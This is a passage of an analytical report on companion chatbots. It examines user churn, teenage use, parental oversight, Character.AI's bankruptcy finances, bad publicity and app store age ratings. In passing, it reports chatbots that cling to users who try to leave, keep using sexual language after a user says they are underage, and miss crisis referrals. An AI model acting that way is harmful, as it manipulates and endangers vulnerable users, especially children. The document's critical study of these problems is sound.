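**Cancellations** are the best documented, thanks to surveys of users. Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using Character.AI after roughly a year. Nearly two thirds of the original sample never answered, and heavier users were less likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. People who quit within their first month weren't eligible to take part.

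People who used the chatbot more heavily at the start were more likely to have stayed, while using it mainly for companionship made no measurable difference. If heavy use does the most harm, the company learns least from cancellations about the users it harms most. It also can't tell from a cancellation alone whether the user was bored, was short of money, had fallen in love or regretted starting.

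**Refunds** are the only one of the three that takes back money the company has already earned. But to claim one, a user has to identify a fault. A user can easily report that a paid feature never appeared, but would find it much harder to say what the company owes them for a year of evenings spent talking to a chatbot.

Reviews mostly come from people who are using the app or have just become unhappy with it. A woman in Vecchione and colleagues' study said that her chatbot had encouraged her to dissect every situation when she could have moved on much faster. Her regret is about the product, but it is unlikely to appear as a one-star review. Vecchione and colleagues also found that recognising such a problem rarely led people to stop.

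#### A penalty that arrives after the money

Churn is the rate at which customers leave. How much it hurts a company depends on when they leave. In the invented example, if every user of the clinging design comes to regret it and leaves in the twelfth month, the company has still earned $120 from each, twice as much as from the mild design. The clinging design would earn less only if users regretted it and left before the sixth month.

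Late regret can still cost the company money if it puts off new customers. On the same figures, former users' warnings would have to keep away half of all prospective customers to wipe out the clinging design's earnings advantage over the mild one. Refunds would have to average $60 per user, or six months' fees, to do the same. Either is possible, but people embarrassed at having loved a chatbot may not warn anyone.

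Early churn is more of a threat. An app that loses most of its users within weeks has to keep finding new ones, so it depends on advertising and its reputation. This gives its developer a reason to make the app a better companion, but just as much reason to make it harder to leave, for instance by sending emails like Noé Campo's to users who fall silent. Either change may produce the same retention figures the following month.

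## What minors and families bear, and whether companies hear of it

Users can cancel, claim a refund or write an angry review. A mother who thinks a chatbot is bad for her son can only make him stop using it, and only if she knows about it. Critics say much of the harm falls on people in her position and on children, who have not paid for anything they could cancel. Whether they are right depends on how many minors use companion chatbots, how the chatbots affect them, and whether parents' disapproval reaches the companies.

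### How many teenagers use companions

Surveys of American children report figures from 4% to 72%, all of which may be accurate. The highest comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked narrower questions in *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center report. The newest survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), includes children as young as nine.

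| Survey | What children reported | Share of all children surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 (1,060 aged 13–17) | Have ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| | Use one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| | Use one for social interaction and relationships | 33% |
| | Use one daily | 13% |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 (1,458 aged 13–17) | Have ever had a casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
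| | Have ever got emotional support or advice from one | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 (1,204 aged 9–17) | Have ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 32% |
| | Do so daily | 4% |
| | Would discuss them with a chatbot before anyone else | 5% |

(Common Sense Media gives the 32% and 4% as 37% and 5% of the children who use AI.)

The 72% includes teenagers who had chatted with a companion only once, however briefly. The 2025 questionnaire excluded homework helpers but included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them "as companions", and teenagers had to decide for themselves what that meant. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, says the 33% figure covers use for social interaction and relationships, which includes practising conversation as well as friendship. So more than half of those who had tried a companion weren't obviously using one for company.

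The gap between 12% and 32% is harder to explain. Common Sense Media ran its survey later and asked about all kinds of AI. It also offered "less than once a month" as an answer, which may have prompted children to remember a single occasion. A girl who asks a chatbot how to make up with a friend has discussed a personal problem, but she might not say she got emotional support.

Some figures grow further as people repeat them. According to Claypool (2026), in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, 10% of teenagers in the 2025 survey found talking to a companion more satisfying than talking to friends, and 21% found it equally satisfying. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* reports that at least 31% enjoyed it more, apparently because the essay added the two figures.

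The 5% who would go to a chatbot first are the closest estimate here of how many children rely on one, and they still amount to nearly two million American children. The share was 16% among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, compared with 2% among those who rated it at 9 or 10.

All these figures may be slight underestimates. SSRS, which ran the 2026 survey, invited children through their parents (*The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026), and Pew recruited teenagers the same way. Children who keep a chatbot relationship secret from their parents might not report it in such a survey.

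### Minors on one service

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in October 2025 and said around 10% of them were under 18, according to eWEEK's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025). That is about two million minors. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the share had fallen as the app evolved.

A second count of minors' accounts emerged when Character.AI went bankrupt and tried to sell its platform, a plan that 42 attorneys general opposed. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that minors held 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million US accounts.

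The two figures are nearly identical, but they measure different things. The company counted people who used the service in a given month, apparently worldwide. The later figure covers American accounts, some of them presumably dormant and some belonging to the same person. Neither figure includes children who gave a false age and went undetected.

### What teenagers say about relying on them

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied how teenagers describe their attachment to chatbots. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms related to attachment, distress and overuse, then used a language model to pick out those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. The final collection held 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as written by teenagers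 were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers.

Many posts describe harms that the writer recognized. Users reported giving up sleep and schoolwork, using the chatbot instead of revising for upcoming exams, and panicking when the site went down. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Another told a character that they were underage, and it continued to use sexual language.

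Others described benefits that would be hard to get elsewhere. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat before using them with people. Another practised romantic conversations and then gained the confidence to speak to a crush. Some supported limits on sexual content but objected to age restrictions that also took away comfort and creative play. One minor had lost an app that helped them cope.

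The researchers searched for accounts of harm, so the study can't show how common harm is. It also has no comparison group, and nobody verified the writers' ages or stories. It does show what some young users do when they notice harm. One kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. The company earned money from this dependence and would have recorded a loyal customer. Another user left over a safety measure, when the platform asked for a face scan to verify their age.

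### Harm shown and harm alleged

The most serious claims come from lawsuits in which bereaved families allege that chatbots contributed to their children's deaths. These claims remain allegations unless a court or other evidence establishes them. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology uses them, along with survey results and a criminal case, to argue for banning some companions for minors, and a hurried reader could assume all three are equally well established. Lawsuits can still reveal things that surveys can't, because they examine one child's chats in detail.

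The evidence outside court supports smaller claims. In the 2026 survey, 17% of children who used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had launched for teenagers in August. The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Missing those referrals is a fault in the product that could lead to a child being injured, but it is not itself an injury.

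No comparable evidence shows that companion chatbots make the average teenager ill or friendless. But the randomised trials that found little harm over a few weeks studied adults and university students, so they can't rule out these effects in thirteen-year-olds.

### Do troubled teenagers seek out chatbots?

In the 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 among children who never used AI.

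Common Sense Media warns that a single survey can't show whether loneliness or AI use came first. AI might make children lonely, lonely children might turn to AI, or something else might cause both. The comparison also covers all AI, not just companion chatbots, so a daily user may be using it only for schoolwork.

The whole gap could exist because lonely children are somewhat more likely to become daily users. The survey's figures imply that about 44% of the children felt lonely at least some of the time. If 29% of those children and 20% of the others became daily users, 54% of daily users would be lonely even if AI affected nobody's loneliness.

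Some of this selection probably happens. Among children who used AI, 45% of those who often or sometimes felt lonely had discussed their feelings with it, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. Claypool cites a survey of 1,000 teenagers by the British charity Internet Matters, in which 12% of companion users said they had nobody else to speak to. Among vulnerable children, such as those with disabilities or special educational needs, the figure was 23%.

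A lonely child can turn to a chatbot and then become lonelier. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research that found that users who turned to AI companions because they were lonely then became more isolated from people offline.

The year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, which wasn't specifically about teenagers, offers a partial test of whether heavy use does lasting damage. If it did, people who used the chatbot heavily at the start should have been worse off a year later, even if they had since cut down. After allowing for well-being at the start and use at the end, the researchers found no such direct link. Lower well-being was associated with continued use, which could mean that the harm fades when people stop, or that unhappy people tend not to stop.

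This uncertainty protects companies. A parent whose daughter was miserable before she found the app can't be sure that it made her worse, and the company can truthfully say she was already miserable. But if troubled children do seek out chatbots, the children least able to cope will be the ones affected when a chatbot manipulates users who say goodbye or fails to recognize a crisis.

### Why a parent's disapproval seldom reaches the company

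In *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (2026), McClain and colleagues report that only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Of the uses parents were asked about, it was the only one a majority opposed. Parents in lower-income households were more open to it, with three in ten saying it would be fine.

To act on that view, parents first have to know what is going on. In the same survey, 51% said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. About three in ten parents weren't sure, and roughly four in ten had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parents Are Underestimating Their Kids' Digital Lives* (2026) found a similar gap among American and Australian families, where 38% of children but only 27% of parents said the child had used generative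 AI in the past week. (Disney and TikTok helped fund that research.)

Parents can know that their child uses ChatGPT without knowing whether the child wants help with chemistry or with heartbreak. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Claypool cites, two thirds of parents said they had "no idea" how their children were interacting with AI.

Children often don't tell their parents, even when something goes wrong with a chatbot. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, only a third of the children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot told a trusted adult, although the Family Online Safety Institute reports that nine in ten children feel able to talk to their parents if something online makes them feel unsafe. About 17 of every 100 children who use chatbots had such an experience, so about six of every 100 told an adult, who might or might not have complained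 to the company.

A parent who finds out about the harm may have nothing to cancel, because many of these services have free versions. The company may also not know that the user it lost was a child. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT, over many days, that the user was 13. The chatbot acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version. When a real child registers as an adult, tells the chatbot their age and later stops using it, the company's records show the loss of a heavy adult user.

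A child whose parent bans one app can also switch to another. Claypool cites a count of at least 337 companion apps earning revenue in 2025, more than a third of them released that year. Attachment to a particular companion discourages switching a little. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection said they could rebuild their character on another service, but it wouldn't feel like the same companion. For a child who felt the same way, a parent's ban would be more effective and more painful.

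### What companies learn without being told

Companies can learn from the chats they hold that some users are in trouble, even if no parent writes to them. Hong reports that the data Character.AI put up for sale included internal risk scores for users it had flagged. Claypool describes a Harvard case study of Replika, in which the company's own research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as trauma, divorce, terminal illness or bipolar disorder. Executives considered making Replika a mental health app but decided against it. The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the "health and PR risks" of catering to people close to crisis.

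A company can know a lot about its vulnerable users and still have no financial reason to treat them differently. Kuyda's remark suggests that fear of bad publicity led Replika to avoid presenting itself as a treatment, but the same people kept using the app.

### Parental controls and payment

Defenders of the market can reply that parents usually buy the phone and hold the bank card, so they have more power than a stranger who disapproves. Many parents do use that power. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 49% of families with smartphones had parental controls on the phones, and 68% had at least one household rule about using them. More than 80% of the parents and children who had controls said the controls worked.

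Controls inside individual services seem to reach far fewer children, though the figures are old and are for social media apps. Social Media Today quotes a Washington Post report that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision on by the end of 2022. An NBC News article circulated by The Hill put the figure below 1% for Snapchat, whose parental tools also cover its chatbot. Parents have to set up the controls separately for each service, and they have to know that their child uses it.

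According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, parents can manage a teenager's ChatGPT settings only after the teenager accepts an invitation or sends one. In August 2026, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, listed the number of families with linked accounts among the things nobody outside OpenAI knew.

Parents who link their account to their teenager's ChatGPT account are supposed to get alerts about dangerous conversations. Youth AI Safety Institute testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process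 for linking accounts. Testers' prompts may not resemble real teenagers' chats, and sending alerts only after a pattern emerges will cause fewer false alarms. But parents who get no alert may reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong.

Blocking an app on the phone is simpler, and it works well for a dedicated companion app. It works less well for a general assistant. Of the children who use AI, 85% use it for schoolwork, so a parent who blocks ChatGPT to stop a child from confiding in it late at night also blocks homework help. And 44% use AI on a school computer or tablet, where a parent's controls may not apply.

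Parents have limited power as paying customers, because most users of apps such as Talkie pay nothing. When a parent bans a free app, the company loses only the small amount advertisers would have paid to reach that child. eWEEK reported that Character.AI was on course for about $50 million a year in revenue from its 20 million monthly users, or $2.50 each. If 100,000 families removed the app, the company would lose about $250,000 a year, half a percent of its revenue. Losing every minor would have cost it about $5 million, and probably less because minors are less likely to subscribe.

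Parental controls can protect an individual child well while barely affecting the company's reasons for designing the app as it does. To cost the company more than $2.50, a parent has to involve a journalist, an app store or a court.

### Partners and other relatives

There is much less evidence about the families of adult users, and most of it comes from the users. Zhang and colleagues found a weak link between heavier use of Character.AI and less time with other people. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent about a sixth of a standard deviation less time with people in person. The researchers didn't ask whether the lost time was with family or with others.

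For a user's spouse, the usual problem is probably lost conversation rather than romantic rivalry. When participants described their relationship with a chatbot, about four in ten descriptions were of a supportive companion, and fewer than 4% were of a romantic or intimate partner.

The Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano showed no sign of widespread damage to relationships. But De Freitas notes that participants with a stronger desire for connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. These effects were also self-reported, and a spouse might disagree with a participant who believes their marriage is unaffected.

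Relatives can influence the company in one way, through the user. Someone who loves his wife will count some of her unhappiness as his own, and if she tells him she misses him, he may cancel. Economists would say he has internalised part of the externality. This works best in affectionate households where people talk to each other, and worst where the chatbot has already replaced those conversations. A young child has less influence than a spouse, since a four-year-old can't explain that Dad has been distracted all evening.

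The complaints that families have taken to Meetali Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law, show that some relatives believe they have suffered, but not how many others have, or how badly. Better evidence would come from a study that interviewed both members of a couple separately, before one of them started using a companion chatbot and again a year later.

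## Has bad publicity cost companion companies money?

Character.AI, which had the worst publicity of any companion company, went bankrupt in October 2026. It was spending far more than it earned before most people had heard of any harm, and its figures suggest it would have been in serious trouble even without the bad publicity. If the publicity did cause the bankruptcy, defenders of the market could cite it as a striking example of a bad reputation bringing down a company when parents' disapproval alone couldn't.

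### From a billion dollars to an auction

Character.AI was one of the first chatbot services to become popular after ChatGPT. Investors valued it at about $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). By that May, it was reporting close to 200 million visits a month (for coverage of its rise, see Fortune, 2023).

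| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Investors put in $150 million and value the company at $1 billion |
| August 2024 | Google agrees to license its technology and rehire its two founders, in a deal worth about $2.7 billion |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues over the death of her 14-year-old son, the first death connected with the service to become widely known |
| 29 October 2025 | The company announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
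| 12 October 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy and looks for a buyer |
| 2 December 2026 | The company announces the winning bids at auction |

The founders and dozens of other employees had therefore left before the first lawsuit. Most of Google's money must have left the company too, because even losses of $20 million a month between the deal and the bankruptcy would have used up only about half a billion dollars. The rest presumably went to Character.AI's shareholders, in which case its 2023 backers were paid before the public heard about the death.

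Reports of the sale give different prices partly because there are two buyers. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid for the platform's brand, website, apps and AI models at over $32 million in cash and "other valuable consideration". A figure of $24.7 million has also circulated. It may count only the cash, but the announcement doesn't say how much of the bid is cash. Disney is paying a separate $20 million, mostly for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

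The bids total more than $52 million, about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, so shareholders will probably get little or nothing. Both sales still need court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

The service is meant to continue. *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) describes the winning bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as a mystery company. The buyer will take over adults' accounts and chat histories but not those of minors. Bankruptcy has been very costly for Character.AI's owners, but an adult user who is attached to a chatbot may notice hardly any difference.

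### Revenue grew after the first lawsuit

If bad publicity had driven customers away, revenue should have fallen after October 2024. It seems to have risen.

The best figures come from a court declaration by Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams. Koebler (2026) reported on the declaration in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats the numbers from that article. Monthly subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million and was at times less than $1 million. Monthly revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million.

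Neither article dates the record month, but it almost certainly came at least eight months after Garcia sued. Monthly subscription revenue never exceeded $2.8 million, so at least $2.5 million of the record month's revenue came from something else. The company launched ads in its app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

Other figures from 2025 are consistent with this. 刘佳 (2026), in *一家AI明星公司申请破产* ("An AI star company files for bankruptcy"), reports that Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, put revenue at just over $30 million a year. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reports that the company expected revenue to reach a rate of $50 million a year.

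Bad publicity may still have cost the company money. Revenue rose partly because the company had started selling ads, which can bring in more money even while users are leaving, and it might have risen faster without the lawsuits. The visits counted in 2023 can't be compared with the 20 million monthly users of 2025, since one person can make many visits.

Growth seems to have slowed for other reasons. 刘佳 quotes Yang Zhilin, founder of the Chinese AI company Moonshot, as saying in November 2024 that Character.AI had gathered many users early on but then struggled to reach a wider public. He said this only a month after the first lawsuit, too soon for the lawsuit to explain much of the slowdown.

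#### The effect of the ban

The ban on minors' chats can't explain much of the lost money either. Losing every minor would have cost the company about $5 million a year, or $0.4 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month, about twenty times as much.

The ban could have cost more than that if age checks also drove adults away. But adults had other reasons to leave. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes users angry about ads, usage limits, fewer models and frustrating guardrails. Some of those changes were meant to save or raise money and others to make the service safer, so even a sharp fall in users would be hard to attribute to the ban.

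A count of monthly users for early 2026 would help more than the count of American accounts that emerged in the bankruptcy.

### A company that lost money on its users

When a bakery loses a customer, it loses the profit on a loaf. Character.AI may have been better off without many of its users.

In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing, or about $6 a year for each of its 20 million monthly users. Each user brought in about $2.50 a year. Some of the computing went on developing models, so serving a user cost less than $6. But if it cost more than $2.50, the company lost money on the average user even before paying salaries, and a parent who deleted the app from a child's phone would have slightly reduced its losses.

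According to Anand, Character.AI's users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the service. 刘佳 concludes that the company never showed it could turn those hours into enough revenue. Attachment reliably raised the company's costs but was much less reliable at raising its revenue, which weakens the critics' premise that attachment raises revenue, at least for a company whose users mostly pay nothing.

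Spending was even higher relative to revenue in 2024, when computing cost $13.8 million a month, nearly five times what subscriptions brought in during their best month. Adams told the court that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times".

#### How much of the failure publicity can explain

The company gave several explanations for its bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), its announcement to users, cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) attributes that phrase to the chief executive. A court filing lists high costs first, then possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. Koebler reports that, according to the company's filings, legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but the business was unsustainable even without them.

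The numbers support the company's account that its costs were to blame. A company looking for a buyer does have a motive to blame costs, because a new owner can cut them more easily than repair a reputation.

From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits, an average of about $9.5 million a month. Even if it had matched its record monthly revenue of $5.3 million throughout that period, it would have fallen short by about $4.2 million a month before paying for rent, marketing, app store commissions and lawyers.

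The company would have needed about 80% more revenue than in its best month just to cover computing and pay. Bad publicity alone could explain the failure only if it had cost the company that much revenue. Even then, some of that revenue would have come from extra users, who would have raised computing costs.

The same figures limit how much the company can have spent on lawyers. If it lost $9 million a month and earned no more than $5.3 million, its total costs were at most $14.3 million. Subtracting computing and pay leaves $4.8 million for everything else. So legal costs could have made up about half of the monthly loss at the very most, and probably far less. (This is approximate, since the loss is for August and the costs are averages over eight months.)

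Legal bills aren't market feedback, because the company would have owed its lawyers the same amount even if every customer, advertiser and investor had stayed.

### Did publicity put investors off?

A company can keep operating at a loss as long as someone keeps lending to it or investing in it. MiniMax, which owns Talkie, lost far more than it earned in 2025 and still went ahead with plans to sell shares in Hong Kong. Koebler makes a similar point about larger American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue.

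Character.AI needed such a rescue, and PYMNTS reports that it explored a sale or new funding in 2025. It filed for bankruptcy the following year, so it evidently didn't find enough money.

Bad publicity could have done the most damage by deterring investors, even if it drove away no users. Anyone who invested would have been taking on lawsuits of unknown size and a name that many parents associated with a child's death.

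But investors had other reasons to refuse. The founders had left, and Google held a licence to the technology. PYMNTS calls this kind of deal a "reverse acquihire", in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and pays to license its technology, and notes that the startup left behind often struggles to survive. The coding startup Windsurf made a similar deal with Google in July 2025 and was soon sold to another company, though it had faced no comparable scandal.

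Many employees left Character.AI too. According to the filing, they had begun to doubt its long-term prospects. Their doubts could have come from the lawsuits, the losses or the founders' departure.

Character.AI was most likely already failing, and the lawsuits made a rescue harder. How much harder is unclear, because potential investors' reasons for turning the company down aren't public.

Executives at other companies may also draw a lesson from the bankruptcy that does little for users' safety. A company's failure deters harmful design only if others believe harmful design caused it. Someone who reads Adams's figures is more likely to conclude that a companion company should use cheaper models, limit free chats and start selling ads sooner.

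### What the publicity did change

Journalists did get Character.AI to act, often on the specific problems they had found. Harrison Dupré's *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026) describes finding, soon after the first lawsuit, many characters devoted to suicide, and calls the company's moderation deeply reactive. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company took down several characters, including one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, after The Bureau of Investigative Journalism flagged them.

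Removing a character makes sense for a company that wants to end a bad news story cheaply, but users could create another one. This approach also leaves reporters doing some of the company's safety checks.

The ban on minors' chats went much further. The company first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then lowered the limit to zero. It offered them tools for making videos and stories instead, and introduced a new system for checking ages. According to Nolan, the company said it was responding at least partly to questions from regulators. Fear of the law clearly helped bring about the ban, and the market may have helped too.

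Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but pointed out that it did not change the features that make people emotionally dependent, which affect adults too. In terms of the invented example, publicity changed who could use the clinging design but did not make the company switch to the mild one.

Disney also reacted to the harm, demanding in September 2025 that Character.AI remove Disney characters. In a letter quoted by the Kentucky Attorney General, Disney alleged that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative and that they were "extraordinarily damaging Disney's reputation and goodwill". Disney was also defending its copyright, and might have sent the letter even if every chatbot had been harmless. But a company worried about its reputation can deprive a companion company of characters that users want, even if no user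 complains.

A year later, Disney, which had complained about damage to its own reputation, bid for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. A second bidder, Immersive Holdings, is standing by to buy the platform if the first deal falls through. So some of the company's assets, including its brand, kept some value despite the scandal.

### Chai, Replika and Meta

One company's experience isn't enough to show what bad publicity does in general. Three others had bad publicity of different kinds, and none of them clearly lost money because of it.

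**Chai** reportedly grew after its scandal. In March 2023, a Belgian widow alleged that her husband had died by suicide after six weeks of intensive chats on its app. A few months later, Fortune reported that Chai had fewer than a million downloads. By 2026, the company reportedly had more than 1.4 million daily users and revenue of $120 million a year. That revenue is nearly twice what Character.AI would have earned in a year if every month had matched its best.

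A companion company can keep growing after a publicised death. The report may still have hurt Chai. Chai was small and the market was growing fast, so it might have grown even faster without the report. Many readers may also never have learned which company was involved. Headlines often named the chatbot, Eliza, and a worried parent who searched an app store for "Eliza" wouldn't necessarily have found Chai.

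Chai's revenue doesn't show that its business is healthy either. The company has also struggled with computing costs, and in January 2026 it stopped offering free access in some countries.

Replika earns $24–30 million a year from about 2 million monthly users, according to an undated estimate by Sacra. That is $12–15 per user, roughly five or six times as much as Character.AI earned. A company that earns more per user loses more revenue when one leaves, so it has more reason to keep users happy. But a single estimate can't show whether revenue fell after any of Replika's controversies, including the one in 2023 over erotic role-play.

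Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was criticized in 2025. According to Nolan, internal documents obtained by Reuters suggested that its guidelines let its chatbot have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta replied that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. It later announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters.

Any loss would be almost impossible to see in Meta's accounts. The company takes in well over $100 billion a year, nearly all of it from advertising across its services. If the reports had cost it $64 million a year, about twelve times what Character.AI earned in its best month, the loss would be less than 0.1% of Meta's revenue.

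Yet Meta did act, so publicity can influence a company without a visible loss of money. Managers may act because they expect a loss, fear regulators, or are ashamed, and no one can tell which from sales figures.

### What a fair comparison would need

These four companies differ in almost everything that affects whether a business survives. Character.AI had huge computing costs and many users who paid nothing. Replika had fewer users and charged them more. Meta could absorb large losses. The companies would have fared differently even without press coverage.

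A fair test would follow the same product month by month, before and after the bad news. It would also need a similar group of customers who hadn't heard the news, to show what would have happened without it. The test would have to include small apps that closed after a scandal, because looking only at surviving companies can make bad publicity seem harmless.

The Belgian case offers one way to estimate the effect of bad publicity, because coverage was probably heaviest in Belgium. Suppose, with invented figures, that new downloads of Chai fell by 30% in Belgium in the month after the report and by 5% in the Netherlands. About 25 percentage points of the Belgian fall would then be due to the news. The true effect would probably be somewhat larger, since some Dutch people would also have read about the case. Firms that track app downloads could make this comparison for Chai in 2023, and a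 similar one for Character.AI in October 2024.

Downloads measure only the reaction of people who don't yet use the product, and they probably find it easiest to stay away. To learn whether attached users left, researchers would need the company's cancellation records. They would also have to separate the effect of the news from the effect of any changes the company made in response, such as the guardrails and age checks that Character.AI's users disliked.

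### Where Character.AI's users went

When a company becomes stricter, some of its users move to a laxer rival, which economists call displacement. A safety measure can therefore help companies that take fewer precautions.

In June 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism described how developers of rival apps recruit users. After Character.AI announced its ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with pleas for alternatives. Noé Campo, who launched Seewa AI in March, keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit communities where he can promote it. Dennis Colley, who was openly recruiting people leaving Character.AI, said the core users of his app HereHaven were aged "16 to 25, give or take". Minh Luong got his first 10,000 users for OpenCharacter by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers.

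The Bureau reviewed dozens of these platforms. Many required no real proof of age, and often users only had to tick a box. Some offered characters built around incest, coercion or self-harm. OpenCharacter let users connect AI models with their safety guardrails removed. Campo and Luong could read private chats, although Campo's site promised that conversations were encrypted.

So some users moved to services with weaker protection, but the Bureau's figures don't show how many. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month. OpenCharacter had 100,000 users, by Luong's count. Even if both services' users had all been minors who came from Character.AI, they would equal only about 5% of the roughly two million minors who used Character.AI in October 2025.

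Larger uncensored services may have drawn away many more teenagers. The Bureau cites an analysis of 110 companion sites that found 46 to 91 million visits a month from the UK. But the Bureau gives no earlier count for comparison, and one person can make many visits. Other teenagers may have given up companion chatbots, moved to a general assistant, or lied about their age and stayed.

A ban can reduce total harm even if some users move to a worse app, so it matters how many move. Suppose 100 teenagers lose access to an app, 20 move to one that does three times as much harm, and the rest stop. Total harm falls by 40%, because 20 teenagers at three times the harm equal 60 at the original level. The ban would increase total harm only if more than a third of them moved. If the new app were ten times as harmful, that threshold would fall to a tenth.

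Bad publicity is unlikely to restrain the smallest apps, because a reporter who exposes one still has dozens more to investigate. Their developers also know that safeguards can lose them users. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age checks would drive users away. He said a developer who cared only about money would "drop all guardrails", though he had still raised his own app's minimum age from 13 to 16.

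## Do app stores and advertisers act when users do not?

Reporters can investigate only a few companion apps, but Apple and Google can reject any app or remove it from their stores. Advertisers can also stop buying space in an app, so either group could punish a company for harm that its own users don't mind.

Apple has removed several companion apps, and where it gave a clear reason, it cited objectionable content. Many advertisers don't even know which apps they are paying.

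### Who decides an app's age rating

Developers largely rate their own apps. Apple gives them a questionnaire about what the app contains and what it can do, and calculates a rating from the answers.

Until 2025 Apple's App Store age ratings were 4+, 9+, 12+ and 17+. Apple kept the lowest two and replaced the others with 13+, 16+ and 18+, according to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings*. It first assigned every app a new rating based on the developer's old answers. Developers then had until 31 January 2026 to answer new questions about topics such as in-app controls, wellness content and violence, or they would be unable to submit updates. In July 2026 Apple added questions about social media features, and any app with a feed must be rated at least 13+.

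Parents now get finer categories, but Apple still calculates them from what developers declare. None of the new topics MacRumors lists covers simulated relationships or characters that plead with users to stay.

The ad-quality firm DeepSee surveyed the ratings of companion and character apps in July 2026, and PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, describes the results. DeepSee collected 4,346 listings, 1,464 on Google Play and 2,882 on Apple's App Store. These covered about 4,040 different apps, since 306 were in both stores. DeepSee sorted Apple's listings by the old categories.

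Sixty percent of the listings had a rating that made them available to minors, meaning Teen or lower on Google Play and 12+ or lower on the App Store. The share was 51% on the App Store and just over three quarters on Google Play. The App Store had 1,058 listings rated 4+, a category for apps with "no objectionable material", including one called ChatBot My Virtual Girlfriend.

Apple's age ratings look better when popular apps count for more. Apps rated 17+ were about half of its listings but received 81% of all user ratings. They included Character.AI, PolyBuzz, Chai and Replika. The girlfriend apps rated 4+ were mostly obscure. On Google Play, by contrast, Character.AI and Talkie were both rated Teen and had 50 million downloads each.

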